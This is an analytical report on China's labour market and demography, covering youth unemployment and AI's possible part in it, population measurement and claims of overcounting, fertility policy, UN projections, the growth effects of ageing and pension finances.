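The tutoring rules probably explain a good part of that first rise, but they don't explain the rate since 2024 well. Someone who lost a tutoring job at 24 is now 29 and no longer counted in the youth figures. The remaining effect is the loss of an industry that would otherwise be hiring each year's graduates.

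### AI and junior office work

Youth unemployment had already reached 19.9% in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI did not cause the original surge. It is harder to judge whether AI has worsened youth unemployment since then.

Chen and colleagues scored each occupation from 0 to 1 for how much of its work a language model could do, then compared each occupation's share of job adverts in late 2023 with its share in early 2026. The fitted slope was −1.33 in logarithms. Accountants score about 0.49 and delivery riders about 0.15, so on average an occupation like accounting would have lost 36% of its share relative to one like delivery. The correlation is −0.25, so exposure to AI accounts for only about 6% of the variation between occupations. Chen and colleagues say that a downturn in demand would explain the pattern as well as technology would, since sales work is among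 the categories that shrank most.

Sangdan and Tang report in *In Depth* that hiring demand on the recruitment site Zhaopin in the first quarter of 2026 was 29% lower than a year earlier for editors and 23% lower for customer service staff, but 73% higher for jobs requiring skill with language models. Demand for translators fell sharply in 2024 and had begun to recover by 2026, as employers combined translation with negotiating and looking after clients. Many workers in the article see falling revenue and the wider slowdown as the main pressures, and AI as a way for struggling firms to manage with fewer people.

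AI could also hurt the young without causing layoffs. Zhang Dandan argues in Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that companies are freezing or reducing recruitment while keeping their existing staff. Weak demand has the same effect, so the two are hard to separate, even for American researchers, who have better data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares young people in exposed jobs with those in other jobs, after allowing for the same gap among older workers. Young workers in exposed jobs did worse in employer records, but in a national household survey the estimate shrank from −0.127 to −0.020 under a different specification, which is indistinguishable from zero.

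The evidence so far suggests that AI has probably contributed to youth unemployment in some office jobs but accounts for a small part of the total. Weak hiring and the growing supply of graduates explain more, because they affect every sector and began before AI tools spread.

### How large the problem is

The NBS publishes monthly unemployment rates by age without headcounts, but two calculations give a fair idea of the numbers. The first uses only the October 2026 rates. The news site TMTPost lists 17.2% for ages 16 to 24, 7.3% for 25 to 29, 3.9% for 30 to 59 and 5.1% overall. If *y* is the under-25s' share of the urban labour force and nobody were aged 25 to 29, then

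17.2*y* + 3.9(1 − *y*) = 5.1

which gives *y* = 9%. Adding people aged 25 to 29 lowers the answer, so 9% is roughly an upper limit, ignoring the over-60s. Unemployed young people are then at most about 1.6% of the urban labour force.

About 18 million young people outside education were in the labour force in 2023. At an unemployment rate of 17.2%, 3.1 million of them would be out of work, or around 0.6% of the urban labour force of about 500 million. Even if they all had jobs and produced as much as the average urban worker, urban output would be only about 0.6% higher, and beginners usually produce less than that.

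Counting everyone whom Zhang included in the 46.5% has a larger effect. Adding 16 million people to both the unemployed and the labour force would raise the overall urban rate from about 5% to about 8%. That is an upper limit, but it is high enough that young people who have stopped looking for work could represent a larger loss than those counted in the official rate.

Unemployment among older workers matters more to the economy. If people aged 30 to 59 make up three-quarters of the urban labour force, their unemployment rate of 3.9% means nearly 15 million are out of work, almost five times the number of jobless young people. A one-point rise in that rate would add more people to the unemployed than the total number of jobless young people. No such rise has happened. The rate stayed at 3.9% for four months to October, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment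 rate continues to fall* (2026).

### What the steady rate leaves out

An unemployment rate measures whether people have work, not how much they earn. Sangdan and Tang describe a data analyst who took a 30% pay cut to move into manufacturing, and a designer who found that jobs that once paid 10,000 yuan a month now paid 5,000 to 8,000. These are individual cases, but such losses would not change the unemployment rate for ages 30 to 59.

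The same applies to people who turn to gig work. Hong Kong Labour Rights Monitor, a campaign group, estimates that around 240 million people were in flexible employment in 2024, equal to about half of urban employment. This includes freelancers and the self-employed as well as couriers and ride-hailing drivers, so only some of them have failed to find something better. *China's unemployment rate is 5%*, published by the Shanghai business school CEIBS, notes that the number of people claiming unemployment benefit has more than doubled while the unemployment rate has stayed near 5%. It argues that weak demand now pushes people into flexible work instead of unemployment, and that officials who watch only the rate may do too little in response.

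Employees of Chinese companies worked an average of 48.3 hours a week in October, Zhang of the Beijing News reported, so short hours are not the typical problem for people with jobs. Firms appear to be getting long hours from their existing staff while young people are out of work.

Migrants who return to their villages are also no longer counted in the urban unemployment rate. If 5 million unemployed migrants left, a 5.1% rate in a labour force of 500 million would fall to 4.1% with no new jobs. But there is little sign of a mass return, as the number of migrants working away from their home area rose slightly in 2025. Work has become slightly harder to find for those still in the cities. The jobless rate for rural migrants rose from 4.5% (Gov.cn, 2025) in October 2025 to 4.8% a year later.

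### Lasting losses of income

The best-supported worry about youth unemployment is that it lowers people's earnings for years. Lisa Kahn (2010) followed white American men who graduated from college between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of national unemployment in the year they graduated, they earned 6% to 7% less at first and still about 2.5% less 15 years later. In Canada, Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that graduates who started work in a typical recession earned 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten, as they moved to better employers. Graduates from weaker colleges and lower-paid subjects recovered more slowly, and some never did.

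Japan is the closest parallel to China. Large companies there recruited new graduates once a year and rarely hired people who had not found a job when they graduated. Yuji Genda, Ayako Kondo and Souichi Ohta (2010) found that entering the job market in a recession harmed less educated Japanese men for longer than similar Americans, and attributed this to the hiring system and strict rules on dismissal. Many Chinese employers and civil service posts also favour new graduates.

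The American and Canadian estimates don't apply directly to China. They depend on changes in overall unemployment, which has barely moved in China, so they would wrongly predict almost no loss. The mechanism should still apply there because it depends on people taking worse first jobs and learning less in them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites evidence that entering the job market in an ordinary downturn has lasting effects on skills and productivity. Slower income growth also slows spending growth, and young adults without secure work put off buying homes. These effects support a forecast of weaker demand and somewhat slower economic growth.

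### Unrest

Qian warned that youth unemployment could cause political instability in China, as it had in the Arab world and Africa. Research gives this warning some support, but much of that research concerns countries unlike China.

Henrik Urdal's *A Clash of Generations?* (2006) found that armed conflict within countries was more likely between 1950 and 2000 where people aged 15 to 24 made up a larger share of adults. It found the same for terrorism and riots over a shorter period. By this measure, such violence is unlikely in China, where 15- to 24-year-olds were only about 13% of people aged 15 and over in the 2020 census. In the countries most at risk, the share is above a third.

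Filipe Campante and Davin Chor (2012), in *Why Was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, offer an argument that fits China better. They found that people whose income is low for their education are more likely to join demonstrations and strikes, and that schooling in the Arab countries had grown faster than good jobs. Higher education has expanded even more in China. However, Eli Berman and colleagues (2011), in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, found that districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines with higher unemployment had fewer insurgent attacks on government forces. Insurgency differs from student protest, so this finding limits the general claim that unemployment leads to unrest but does not refute Campante and Chor.

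Several governments have faced student uprisings while their economies were growing. South Korean students led the protests that ended military rule in 1987, a year of growth above 10%. In Bangladesh, a dispute over quotas for civil service jobs grew into the movement that drove out Sheikh Hasina in August 2024. Chinese students filled Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the state still assigned most graduates a job. The party used the army to stay in power. A lack of good jobs can be a grievance, but the outcome of these protests depended on how they spread and whether the security forces obeyed orders.

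China's leaders evidently see youth unemployment as partly a political problem. The Jamestown Foundation's *Youth Unemployment Resists Easy Fixes* reports that in April 2026 the Ministry of State Security blamed hostile foreign forces for the spread of "lying flat" among the young, on the same day that the labour ministry announced retraining subsidies and internship quotas. Youth unemployment is a reason to rate the risk of protest higher, but it gives no basis for estimating when protests might come or whether they would threaten the regime.

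### Joblessness and crisis in other countries

Many countries have had youth unemployment as high as China's for years. Qian noted that the rate had hovered around 20% in Spain, Italy and Sweden. The U.S. rate was 9.3% in October 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment Rate* (2026). That is about half the Chinese figure, although the American rate includes students. The table shows annual rates for ages 15 to 24 in five countries at their worst, and what happened to each economy.

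| Country | Youth unemployment | What happened to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 58% (2013) | Debt and banking crisis; GDP fell by about a quarter |
| Spain | 55% (2013) | Banking crisis; GDP fell by about 9% |
| South Africa | About 60% (2020s) | Stagnation |
| South Korea | 16% (1998) | Banking crisis, then a quick recovery |
| Japan | 10% (2003) | Stagnation |

Greece and Spain are weak evidence for forecasts of collapse, because their debt crises came first and drove up youth unemployment. Greek youth unemployment had already been between 22% and 30% from 2000 to 2007, while the economy grew by about 4% a year. Anyone who had predicted a crash from that rate would have been wrong for most of a decade, and the crash that eventually came had a different cause. Both countries remained democracies, although voters abandoned the main parties.

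South Africa shows that mass joblessness can last for years and do serious harm without causing output to collapse or the political system to fall. Its youth unemployment rate has been around 50% or higher since about 2010, and income per head has hardly grown in that time. Riots in July 2021 killed more than 350 people, and in 2024 the African National Congress lost the majority it had held for 30 years.

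A modest youth unemployment rate can accompany severe damage to a generation. In Japan, the share of university graduates who went straight into a job fell from 81% in 1991 to 55% in 2003, when the youth unemployment rate was only 10%. South Korea's youth unemployment rate today is low by international standards, yet leading technology companies there have stopped their open recruitment of juniors. Only 4.4% of job postings in information technology were for entry-level positions, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026).

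Youth unemployment did not start a financial crisis in any of the five countries, and it is hard to see how it would in China. Few jobless 23-year-olds have a mortgage to default on, and most can turn to their parents. The danger would be greater if joblessness spread to the parents, who have debts to repay and children to support. The unemployment rate for ages 30 to 59 is therefore the better warning sign, even though it leaves a lot out.

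## How population decline and ageing are measured and projected

Population is easier to forecast than unemployment, because everyone who will be 20 or older in 2045 is already alive. But the starting figures are estimates. China tries to count everybody only once every ten years, and in between the NBS uses sample surveys, corrected for the people they miss.

### Censuses, surveys and registers

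The National Bureau of Statistics of China (NBS) holds a census in years ending in 0, when enumerators try to reach every home. It surveys about 1% of the population in years ending in 5 and about 0.1% in other years. Its *Communiqué of the 1% National Population Sample Survey in 2025* (2026) reports a sample of 20.52 million people and an estimated population of 1,405.45 million on 1 November 2025. The total includes the armed forces but leaves out Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and foreigners living in China.

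A follow-up survey suggested that interviewers had missed a net 0.72% of people, so the NBS added them back. That correction comes to about 10 million people, more than a year's births. The NBS therefore can't measure a fall of 3 million by subtracting one head count from another. Instead it multiplies the birth and death rates by the average population for the year:

births = 5.63 per 1,000 × 1,406.6 million = 7.92 million

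deaths = 8.04 per 1,000 × 1,406.6 million = 11.31 million

The difference between deaths and births, 3.39 million, equals the published fall in population. This calculation leaves out international migration, whose effect BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, calls negligible.

The 2025 sample should have contained about 115,000 births, enough to estimate the year's total to within about 50,000. A 0.1% sample contains fewer than 10,000 births, which widens the margin of error to around 200,000 or more.

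Birth registration is a third source. Hospitals issue a certificate, which parents use to enter the child in the police household register. Many parents do this late. By the end of 2020 the police had registered 10.04 million of that year's babies, while the NBS estimated 12 million births from the census.

### The figures for 2025

At the end of 2025 China had 1,404.89 million people, of whom 851 million were of working age (16 to 59) and 323 million were 60 or over. BOFIT reports that the working-age population shrank by 6.6 million during the year, while the population aged 60 or over grew by 13 million. This happened because births soared in the 1960s after the famine. Roughly 22 million people turned 60 in 2025, while only about 16 million turned 16.

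The UN counts people as working age from 15 to 64. By that definition, the same population includes about 968 million working-age people, 117 million more than in China's own tables, so figures from the two sources can't be mixed. Estimates of ageing also differ. Emma Zang's *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* gives a projection of 21.7 people aged 65 or over per 100 aged 15 to 64 in 2026, but the NBS figures already give 23.1 for 2025.

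### Fertility, and why births rose in 2024

The number of births depends on how many women are of childbearing age and how many children each has. The total fertility rate measures only the second. Statisticians divide a year's births to women of each age by the number of women of that age, then add up the results for ages 15 to 49. If a tenth of the women at each age from 25 to 34 had a baby that year, and no other women did, the rate would be 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. A population without migration needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself.

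China does not regularly publish its total fertility rate. The last official figure was 1.3 for 2020, according to National Herald's *China's population shrinks for fourth year as births fall 17 pc*. Huang Wenzheng of the YuWa Population Research Institute, a Chinese think tank that campaigns for more support for parents, estimates that the rate fell from 1.1 in 2024 to about 0.96 in 2025, according to Caixin's *China's Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026).

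One year's rate can mislead when couples bring births forward or put them off. Births rose by 520,000 in 2024, far more than sampling error is likely to explain. According to Caixin, they rose because many families prefer a child born in the Year of the Dragon and because couples were catching up after the pandemic. Adom Online's *China records lowest birth rate ever in 2025* (2026) adds that the zodiac may have held births down in 2025, the Year of the Snake. Births averaged 8.73 million a year over 2024 and 2025, below the 9.02 million of 2023, so the downward trend continued.

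Marriages account for most of the pattern, because few Chinese women have children outside marriage. The birth figures below come from Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025* (2026) and are shown with official death figures and the number of marriages registered a year earlier.

| Year | Births (millions) | Deaths (millions) | Marriages the year before (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
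| 2021 | 10.62 | 10.14 | 8.14 |
| 2022 | 9.56 | 10.41 | 7.64 |
| 2023 | 9.02 | 11.10 | 6.83 |
| 2024 | 9.54 | 10.93 | 7.68 |
| 2025 | 7.92 | 11.31 | 6.11 |

Each year had between 1.2 and 1.3 births for every marriage of the year before. Births jumped in 2024 after weddings rose sharply when pandemic restrictions ended, and slumped in 2025 after weddings fell 20%. Couples registered 8.5% more marriages in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier, after the government let them register anywhere in the country. Births may therefore rise a little in 2026, but like the 2024 rise, that would not be a turning point.

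### Has China overcounted its people?

Yi Fuxian, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, has argued for years that officials inflate birth figures. A monograph Yi published in 2026 puts the population at about 1.27 billion, as much as 130 million below the official total, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Tyler Cowen's *China fact (?) of the day* (2026). Local governments have a plausible incentive to overcount, because they receive some money per head. In Asialink's *China's demographic manipulation*, Yi cites Jieshou, a city in Anhui province that reported 51,586 primary school pupils in 2012 when it had 36,234, and collected the extra subsidy. Yi also points out that the 2000 census gave a fertility rate of 1.22, which officials raised to 1.8 based on school enrolment.

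Yi is probably right about children born in the late 1990s. The NBS reported 17.7 million births in 2000, but the 2010 census found only 14.4 million ten-year-olds, and 14.2 million pupils finished middle school in 2015. Official births from late 1995 to late 2000 total about 97 million, but the 2010 census counted 74.9 million people of the matching ages, and the 2020 census counted 74.9 million again, when they were 20 to 24. Parents did hide children from family planning officials, but most of those children would have appeared in official records by their twenties, when they needed papers to marry or take a formal job.

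An inflated birth series does not make the total population wrong by the same amount, though, because the NBS resets the total to each census. For 130 million people not to exist, the censuses would also have to be badly inflated, but their clearest known error is an undercount of young children. The NBS later put births from 2000 to 2010 at 172.5 million, while the 2010 census had found only 160.9 million children born in those years, according to Fortune (2021). The independent demographer He Yafu explained that some parents who had broken the birth limits did not report a child until it had to start school. The 2010 census counted 75.5 million children under five, and the 2020 census counted 85.3 million people aged 10 to 14. This group could not have grown by almost 10 million without immigration, so the 2010 census must have missed many of them.

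Official birth figures since 2010 agree better with other records. Chen (2016) found in *Birth Registration in China* that hospital deliveries from 2011 to 2015 largely matched official births once migrants were included. About 99% of mothers gave birth in hospital by then, so the comparison covers nearly all births.

Yi's newest evidence is the supply of tuberculosis vaccine, which every newborn must receive within 24 hours. Between 2018 and 2020 the government approved about 5.8 million vials a year. Staff must throw away an opened vial after 30 minutes, so Yi estimates that each one serves only 1.2 to 1.6 babies. That implies 7 to 9 million births a year, against more than 14 million in the official figures. But 14.6 million children started primary school in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China, and most of them were born between September 2018 and August 2019,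 when official births ran at about 14.8 million a year. If the vaccine estimate were right, more than 5 million of those pupils would not exist. Schools have had to enter each pupil in a national electronic register since 2014, which makes padding on the scale of Jieshou much harder. The official figures imply 2.4 babies per vial. A vial normally holds at least five doses, so a busy maternity ward could reach that number by vaccinating babies in batches.

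Later enrolment figures have superseded an earlier test by Yi. In the Taipei Times (2023), Yi doubted that births had surged in 2016, after the two-child policy began, because only 17 million children started school in 2022. That intake included children born in the first eight months of 2016, most of whom were conceived before the policy took effect. Children born between September 2016 and August 2017 started school in 2023, when the intake rose to 18.8 million.

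Other administrative counts also exceed Yi's total. China's basic medical insurance had 1.331 billion members at the end of 2025, and officials reported giving at least one dose of Covid-19 vaccine to 1.31 billion people. Neither count is independent of local governments. Zhou Xin, a South China Morning Post editor, argued in *China's census accuracy faces reality check in Covid-19 vaccination and testing* that places unable to use all their allotted vaccine might have inflated their population figures. Some inflation is likely, but an error of 130 million would require insurers, clinics, schools and census takers to have exaggerated by similar amounts.

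If Yi were right, China's population would be older and its GDP per person higher than the official figures show. The overcounted people would nearly all be young, so the share aged 60 or over would be about 25%, not 23%. The economist Dean Baker points out that a population about 10% smaller, with the same GDP, means roughly 10% more output per person.

### What the one-child policy caused

Much of the fall in Chinese fertility came before the one-child policy. In the early 1970s the government began the "later, longer, fewer" campaign, which pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and stop at two. The total fertility rate dropped from about 5.8 in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979 and 1.3 by 2020, so two-thirds of the decline over those 50 years took place in the first nine.

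The campaign caused only part of that first fall. Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits (and Human Costs) of Population Policy*, estimated that the campaign reduced fertility by 0.88 births per woman, or 28% of China's modern fertility decline. Child mortality was also falling and more girls were going to school, both of which tend to reduce family size.

Chinese officials have long said that birth control averted 400 million births. Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang (2013), in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, traced the number to a calculation that extended the birth rates of the 1950s and 1960s forward and attributed the whole shortfall after 1970 to policy. The calculation credits the one-child policy with the decline of the 1970s and assumes that Chinese families would have kept having many children as incomes rose. Wang and colleagues compared China with 16 countries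 that had similar birth rates in 1970 and found that births had fallen steeply there too.

The demographer Daniel Goodkind used the same 16 countries to argue the opposite. *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017) estimated that China would have had 360 to 520 million more people in 2015 without any restrictions since 1971. The low figure comes from a comparison with Vietnam and the high one from a comparison with the 16 countries, which also implies that the one-child limit alone accounted for 400 million. The estimates are so large partly because they include the children and grandchildren that the people never born would have had.

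Estimates of the one-child policy's effect depend on which countries are used to judge what China's fertility would have been without it. The 16 comparison countries had high fertility in 1970, but most of their economies then grew far more slowly than China's. South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand are closer to China in economic growth or culture. None of them limited couples to one child, yet fertility in all three has dropped to about 1.2 births per woman or below. It therefore seems likely that the policy made China's fertility fall earlier, and lower for a time, but that China would have very low fertility today even without it.

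The imbalance between the sexes is easier to attribute to birth limits. Rules that allowed one child, or a second only if the first was a girl, gave couples who wanted a son a reason to abort female fetuses. The sex ratio at birth passed 120 boys per 100 girls in the 2000s. In 2025 it was 111.5, according to the National Health Commission's bulletin, still above the normal range of 103 to 107. At a ratio of 105, that year's births would have included about 120,000 more girls, who could have become mothers in the 2050s.

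### Two children, three children and cash

When the one-child policy ended in 2016, official projections put births in 2025 at 14.33 million, according to *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* (Yi, 2026). The actual number was 45% lower. Births rose in 2016, to 17.9 million on the first estimate and 18.8 million after the 2020 census. In 2017, second births rose by 1.6 million, to 8.8 million, but first births fell by 2.5 million, to 7.2 million. The effect wore off because the new rule helped a limited group, couples who already had one child and wanted another, and not people who were not starting a family. The three-child limit of 2021 had no visible effect, since births fell by about 10% the following year.

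Since 2025 the government has paid families 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three, and by July the 2026 payments had reached 25.16 million people. It has also promised that women will pay nothing out of pocket for pregnancy care and childbirth in 2026. Reuters estimates that all such support could cost around 180 billion yuan in 2026, according to The Standard's *China's population drops for fourth year as fewer babies born* (2026). The Reuters report *China aims to stabilise number of new births with policy support* (2026) suggests that by October 2026 the government's stated aim was only to stabilise births.

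The fall in births in 2025 does not show that the subsidy has failed, because the government announced it in July 2025 and the first babies conceived in response would have arrived in spring 2026. The subsidy is small, however, at 10,800 yuan over three years. That is 2% of the average cost of raising a child to 17, which YuWa, which wants far larger payments, has put at 538,000 yuan.

Many families cite the cost of children, competition in education and job insecurity as reasons for having fewer children, the National Herald reports. People's stated reasons are weak evidence of cause, but research elsewhere supports the role of job insecurity. Emilia Del Bono, Andrea Weber and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer (2012) found that Austrian women who lost their jobs when firms closed or cut staff had 5% to 10% fewer children over the next three to six years, with most of the effect among white-collar workers.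 If Chinese women respond similarly, the weak job market for graduates will reduce births as well as incomes.

Lisa Dettling and Melissa Kearney (2014) found that a $10,000 rise in American house prices raised births among owners by 5% and cut them among non-owners by 2.4%. High prices probably delayed marriage in China, where families often expect a groom to have a flat. But prices have been falling since 2021, and births have fallen too. Most Chinese households own a home, so the loss of wealth may have outweighed the gain to first-time buyers.

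Cost and income do not fully explain differences in birth rates. Guangdong, one of the richest provinces, had 1.003 million births in 2025, the most of any province, and a birth rate above 7 per 1,000, according to Global Times' *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025* (2026). This is partly because young migrants move there, which raises the birth rate without raising the number of children each woman has.

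### Population momentum

A population can go on shrinking long after births stop falling, because its age structure reflects the births of the past 80 years. Demographers call this momentum. The simplest way to see it is to suppose that births stay at the 2025 level for ever, with no migration. Life expectancy was 79.25 years in 2025. Each year's babies would then live about 79 years on average, and the population would eventually settle at

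7.92 million births a year × 79 years = 626 million people

That is 45% of today's population, but the decline would be slow because the large generations born before 2020 would have to die first. At today's death rates, the total would still be around 680 million in 2100.

China's population decline through 2035 is easy to predict because most of it is already settled. The research firm Rhodium Group uses 2024 death rates for each age to calculate that annual deaths will reach around 15 million by 2035. If births stayed at their 2025 level, the population would fall by nearly 60 million between 2026 and 2035, including 7.6 million in 2035.

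Assuming that births will stay constant is optimistic, because it requires fertility to more than double. About 3.7 million of the 7.92 million babies born in 2025 were girls. For that generation to have 7.92 million babies in the 2050s, each woman would need to have an average of 2.1 children, compared with 0.96 at present. If fertility stayed at 0.96, they would have about 3.6 million, so births would fall by more than half in a single generation.

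### What is nearly fixed until 2045

Everyone who will be of working age (16 to 59) in 2040 was born by 2024, so their number can be estimated from the 2020 census and births since, allowing for deaths. The result is roughly 740 million, 13% fewer than in 2025, or a fall of about 0.9% a year. The same method gives 852 million for 2025, against the published 851 million. Caixin reports that the number aged 60 or over may reach 420 million by 2035, and all of those people are now over 50. Only a catastrophe or mass migration could change these figures much. Estimates of how far ageing will slow growth and strain pensions are based on them.

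The number of potential mothers is also known about 20 years ahead. The table shows how many of the girls and young women counted in the 2020 census, and of the girls born since, will be of childbearing age in future years. The few who will die young are not subtracted.

| Year | Women aged 25 to 34 (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 79 |
| 2030 | 69 |
| 2035 | 73 |
| 2040 | 82 |
| 2045 | 79 |
| 2050 | 59 |

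The number of potential mothers falls by 13% by 2030, because few girls were born around 2000. If fertility stayed constant, births would drop to about 7 million a year, then recover to about 8 million around 2040 as the larger generation born between 2006 and 2015 reached its late twenties and early thirties. A government could easily mistake this recovery for a success of its policies. After 2045 the small generations born since 2020 replace them, and the number of potential mothers drops by a quarter in five years.

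The main uncertainty before 2045 is the number of children. The UN's high and low variants assume half a child more or less per woman than its medium projection, which would raise or lower the total population in 2050 by about 80 million, or roughly 6%. The difference compounds after that, because more babies in the 2030s would mean more mothers in the 2060s.

### The UN projections

The UN's latest edition of population figures is still *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024). Its medium variant projects that China's population will fall to 1,260 million in 2050 and 633 million in 2100, 786 million fewer than in 2024. Sun (2024) reported in the South China Morning Post that the UN gives a 50% chance that China will lose more than half its population by the end of the century. The UN's projections start slightly above China's own figures, with 1,416 million for 2025 (Statistics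 Times, 2025) against an NBS average of 1,407 million.

The UN's figure of 633 million is close to the 626 million in the momentum example only by coincidence. With constant births, the population would level off near 626 million in the next century, whereas the UN projects that it will still be falling steeply when it reaches 633 million.

Press reports of the UN's projections differ partly because many still quote older editions, whose medium variants are very different.

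| Edition | China in 2050 (millions) | China in 2100 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,402 | 1,065 |
| 2022 | 1,313 | 767 |
| 2024 | 1,260 | 633 |

In five years the UN cut its projection of China's population by 10% for 2050 and by 41% for 2100. Yi (2022) noted that the 2022 edition also moved the start of the decline ten years earlier. The UN had overestimated fertility, not the number of adults, and an error in fertility takes decades to have its full effect on the total population.

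The current edition may repeat the mistake, because its medium variant has fertility rising slowly from about 1.0 to about 1.35 by 2100, and Huang's estimate for 2025 is already below that starting point. If fertility stayed at 0.96 and life expectancy rose as the UN expects, China would have about 500 million people in 2100. Fertility could recover by more than the UN assumes, but no country whose fertility has fallen as low as China's has yet returned to 2.1.

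## How ageing slows growth, and by how much

Ageing slows growth mainly by shrinking the workforce. This direct effect is easy to estimate, because the number of working-age people in China is nearly fixed until 2040. The indirect effects are harder to estimate. As a population ages, people change how long they work, how much they save and what they buy, and the government has to find more money for pensions. Some of these changes slow growth further, and others reduce the loss.

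### The basic sum

Growth accounting splits output growth into the parts due to labour, capital and productivity. It usually starts from this formula:

Y = A·K^α·(hL)^(1−α)

- Y is real GDP.
- K is the stock of capital, such as buildings, machines and roads.
- L is the number of people working.
- h is the amount of labour each worker supplies, which depends on hours and skills.
- α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1−α is the share that goes to workers.
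- A is total factor productivity, which covers everything else that raises output, from new technology to better management.

For small changes, the formula gives a sum of growth rates, each written as g:

g(Y) = g(A) + α·g(K) + (1−α)·[g(h) + g(L)]

A 1% fall in the number of workers reduces output by 1% multiplied by labour's share of income. This formula assumes that workers earn roughly what they add to output, which is doubtful in an economy where the state influences many prices. A labour share of 0.55 is reasonable for China. *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China*, by IMF economists Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg (2026), uses 0.5.

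In 2025 the working-age population fell by 6.6 million, from about 857.6 million:

6.6 ÷ 857.6 = 0.77%

0.77% × 0.55 = 0.42 percentage points

The smaller workforce thus took about 0.4 points off a growth rate that was officially 5.0%. The working-age population is a fair substitute for the number of workers, since total employment fell by a similar 0.8% in 2024. From 2025 to 2040 the working-age population will shrink by about 0.9% a year, increasing the loss of growth to about 0.5 points.

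The effect of ageing looks larger when compared with China's past. The population aged 15 to 64 grew by 0.93% a year from 1991 to 2019, according to *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023). That added about 0.5 points a year to economic growth, so the shift from adding to growth to reducing it amounts to about 0.9 points. Official growth averaged 9.5% in those years, 4.5 points more than in 2025. The change in the workforce explains only about a fifth of that slowdown.

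This calculation treats capital as given, but firms buy fewer machines when there are fewer people to use them. In the standard model of long-run growth, output eventually falls in the same proportion as labour, so a 0.8% fall in the workforce would end up lowering growth by 0.8 points, not 0.4.

The calculation also estimates what the economy could produce, not what people are buying. The GDP deflator fell by about 1% in 2025 and many young people cannot find work, so China lacks demand more than it lacks workers. While that lasts, a smaller workforce slows growth by less than the calculation implies.

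### What else changes as the population ages

Longer hours are unlikely to make up for fewer workers, because employees of Chinese companies already work more than 48 hours a week on average. If the average fell to 44 over ten years and output per hour stayed the same, growth would lose another 0.5 points a year. There is more room to raise participation (the share of people who work or look for work), particularly among women, many of whom have been able to retire at 50. Drawing in young people outside the labour force could also help, but it would be a one-time gain. If half of the 16 million who were neither studying nor in the labour force in 2023 took jobs, they would replace little more than one year's fall in the working-age population.

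Moving workers off farms can raise output even when the workforce is shrinking. Farming employs just over a fifth of China's workers but produces about 7% of GDP, so output per worker is roughly a quarter of the level in the rest of the economy. Bonthuis and colleagues estimate that if half of the young people entering the rural workforce became urban workers by 2050, GDP would be about 6% higher in that year, or 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. The gain depends partly on hukou reform, and potential movers are getting older. About three in ten migrant workers are already over 50, as are many of those still on farms.

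Better schooling could offset more of the loss. Between the censuses of 2010 and 2020, the average schooling of people aged 16 to 59 rose from 9.67 to 10.75 years, or about 0.11 years annually. If each extra year of schooling makes a worker 8% more productive, a typical estimate, the quality of labour grows by almost 0.9% a year. By the formula, that would add nearly 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, about as much as the shrinking workforce subtracts.

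This improvement will continue for some time, because the people now retiring went to school in the 1970s and early 1980s and had far less education than the graduates replacing them. The 8% is probably too high for new graduates, though, because many are taking jobs that don't need a degree, where they produce little more than a less educated worker would.

Ageing also reduces saving, since people tend to save while they work and spend their savings after they retire. In Bonthuis and colleagues' model, Chinese households save 28% of their income in 2024 and 14% in 2050. They warn that the model may overstate this fall because it leaves out people's wish to leave money to their children. Less saving normally means less money for investment, but China may be able to manage with less. Gross capital formation was exceptionally high in 2025, at 38.8% of GDP, and the returns on it are falling.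 Interest rates in the model drop by a percentage point despite the lower saving, because firms with fewer workers want to borrow less.

Ageing also changes demand. Older people spend more on health care and rarely buy a first home. People who expect a small pension save more before they retire, which weakens spending now. Doubling rural pensions would lower the rural saving rate by 3.4 percentage points and cost 0.6% of GDP by 2050, according to Bonthuis and colleagues.

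### Pensions and the retirement age

At the end of 2025 China had 2.6 people aged 16 to 59 for each person aged 60 or over. By 2040 it will have no more than about 1.8. Most pensions are paid out of the contributions of current workers, so a simple calculation shows why this matters:

contribution rate needed = average pension as a share of the average wage ÷ workers per pensioner

Bonthuis and colleagues put the average urban pension at 44% of the average wage. To cover it, workers and employers would have to pay 17% of wages if there were 2.6 workers per pensioner, and 24% if there were 1.8.

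The official pension contribution rate is already 24%, with 8% coming from workers and 16% from employers. But the calculation assumes that everyone of working age has a job and contributes in full. In 2023 only about 44% of working-age people belonged to a scheme linked to earnings, so government subsidies cover about a quarter of pension spending.

China has two main public pension schemes. The urban employees' scheme had 521 million members in 2023 and pays its retirees an average of more than 40% of GDP per head. The residents' scheme had 545 million members, mostly rural people and gig workers, and pays about 3%, or roughly 250 yuan ($35) a month. The cost of ageing therefore falls mainly on the urban scheme, while hardship is greatest in the countryside.

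The urban scheme's formula for paying out personal accounts makes it more expensive every year. Part of a worker's contributions goes into such an account, and the scheme sets the monthly pension by dividing the balance by a fixed number of months, which has been 139 since 2005 for someone retiring at 60. A balance of 139,000 yuan therefore gives 1,000 yuan a month and runs out in less than 12 years. A 60-year-old can now expect to live almost 22 more years, and the scheme keeps paying after the balance is gone.

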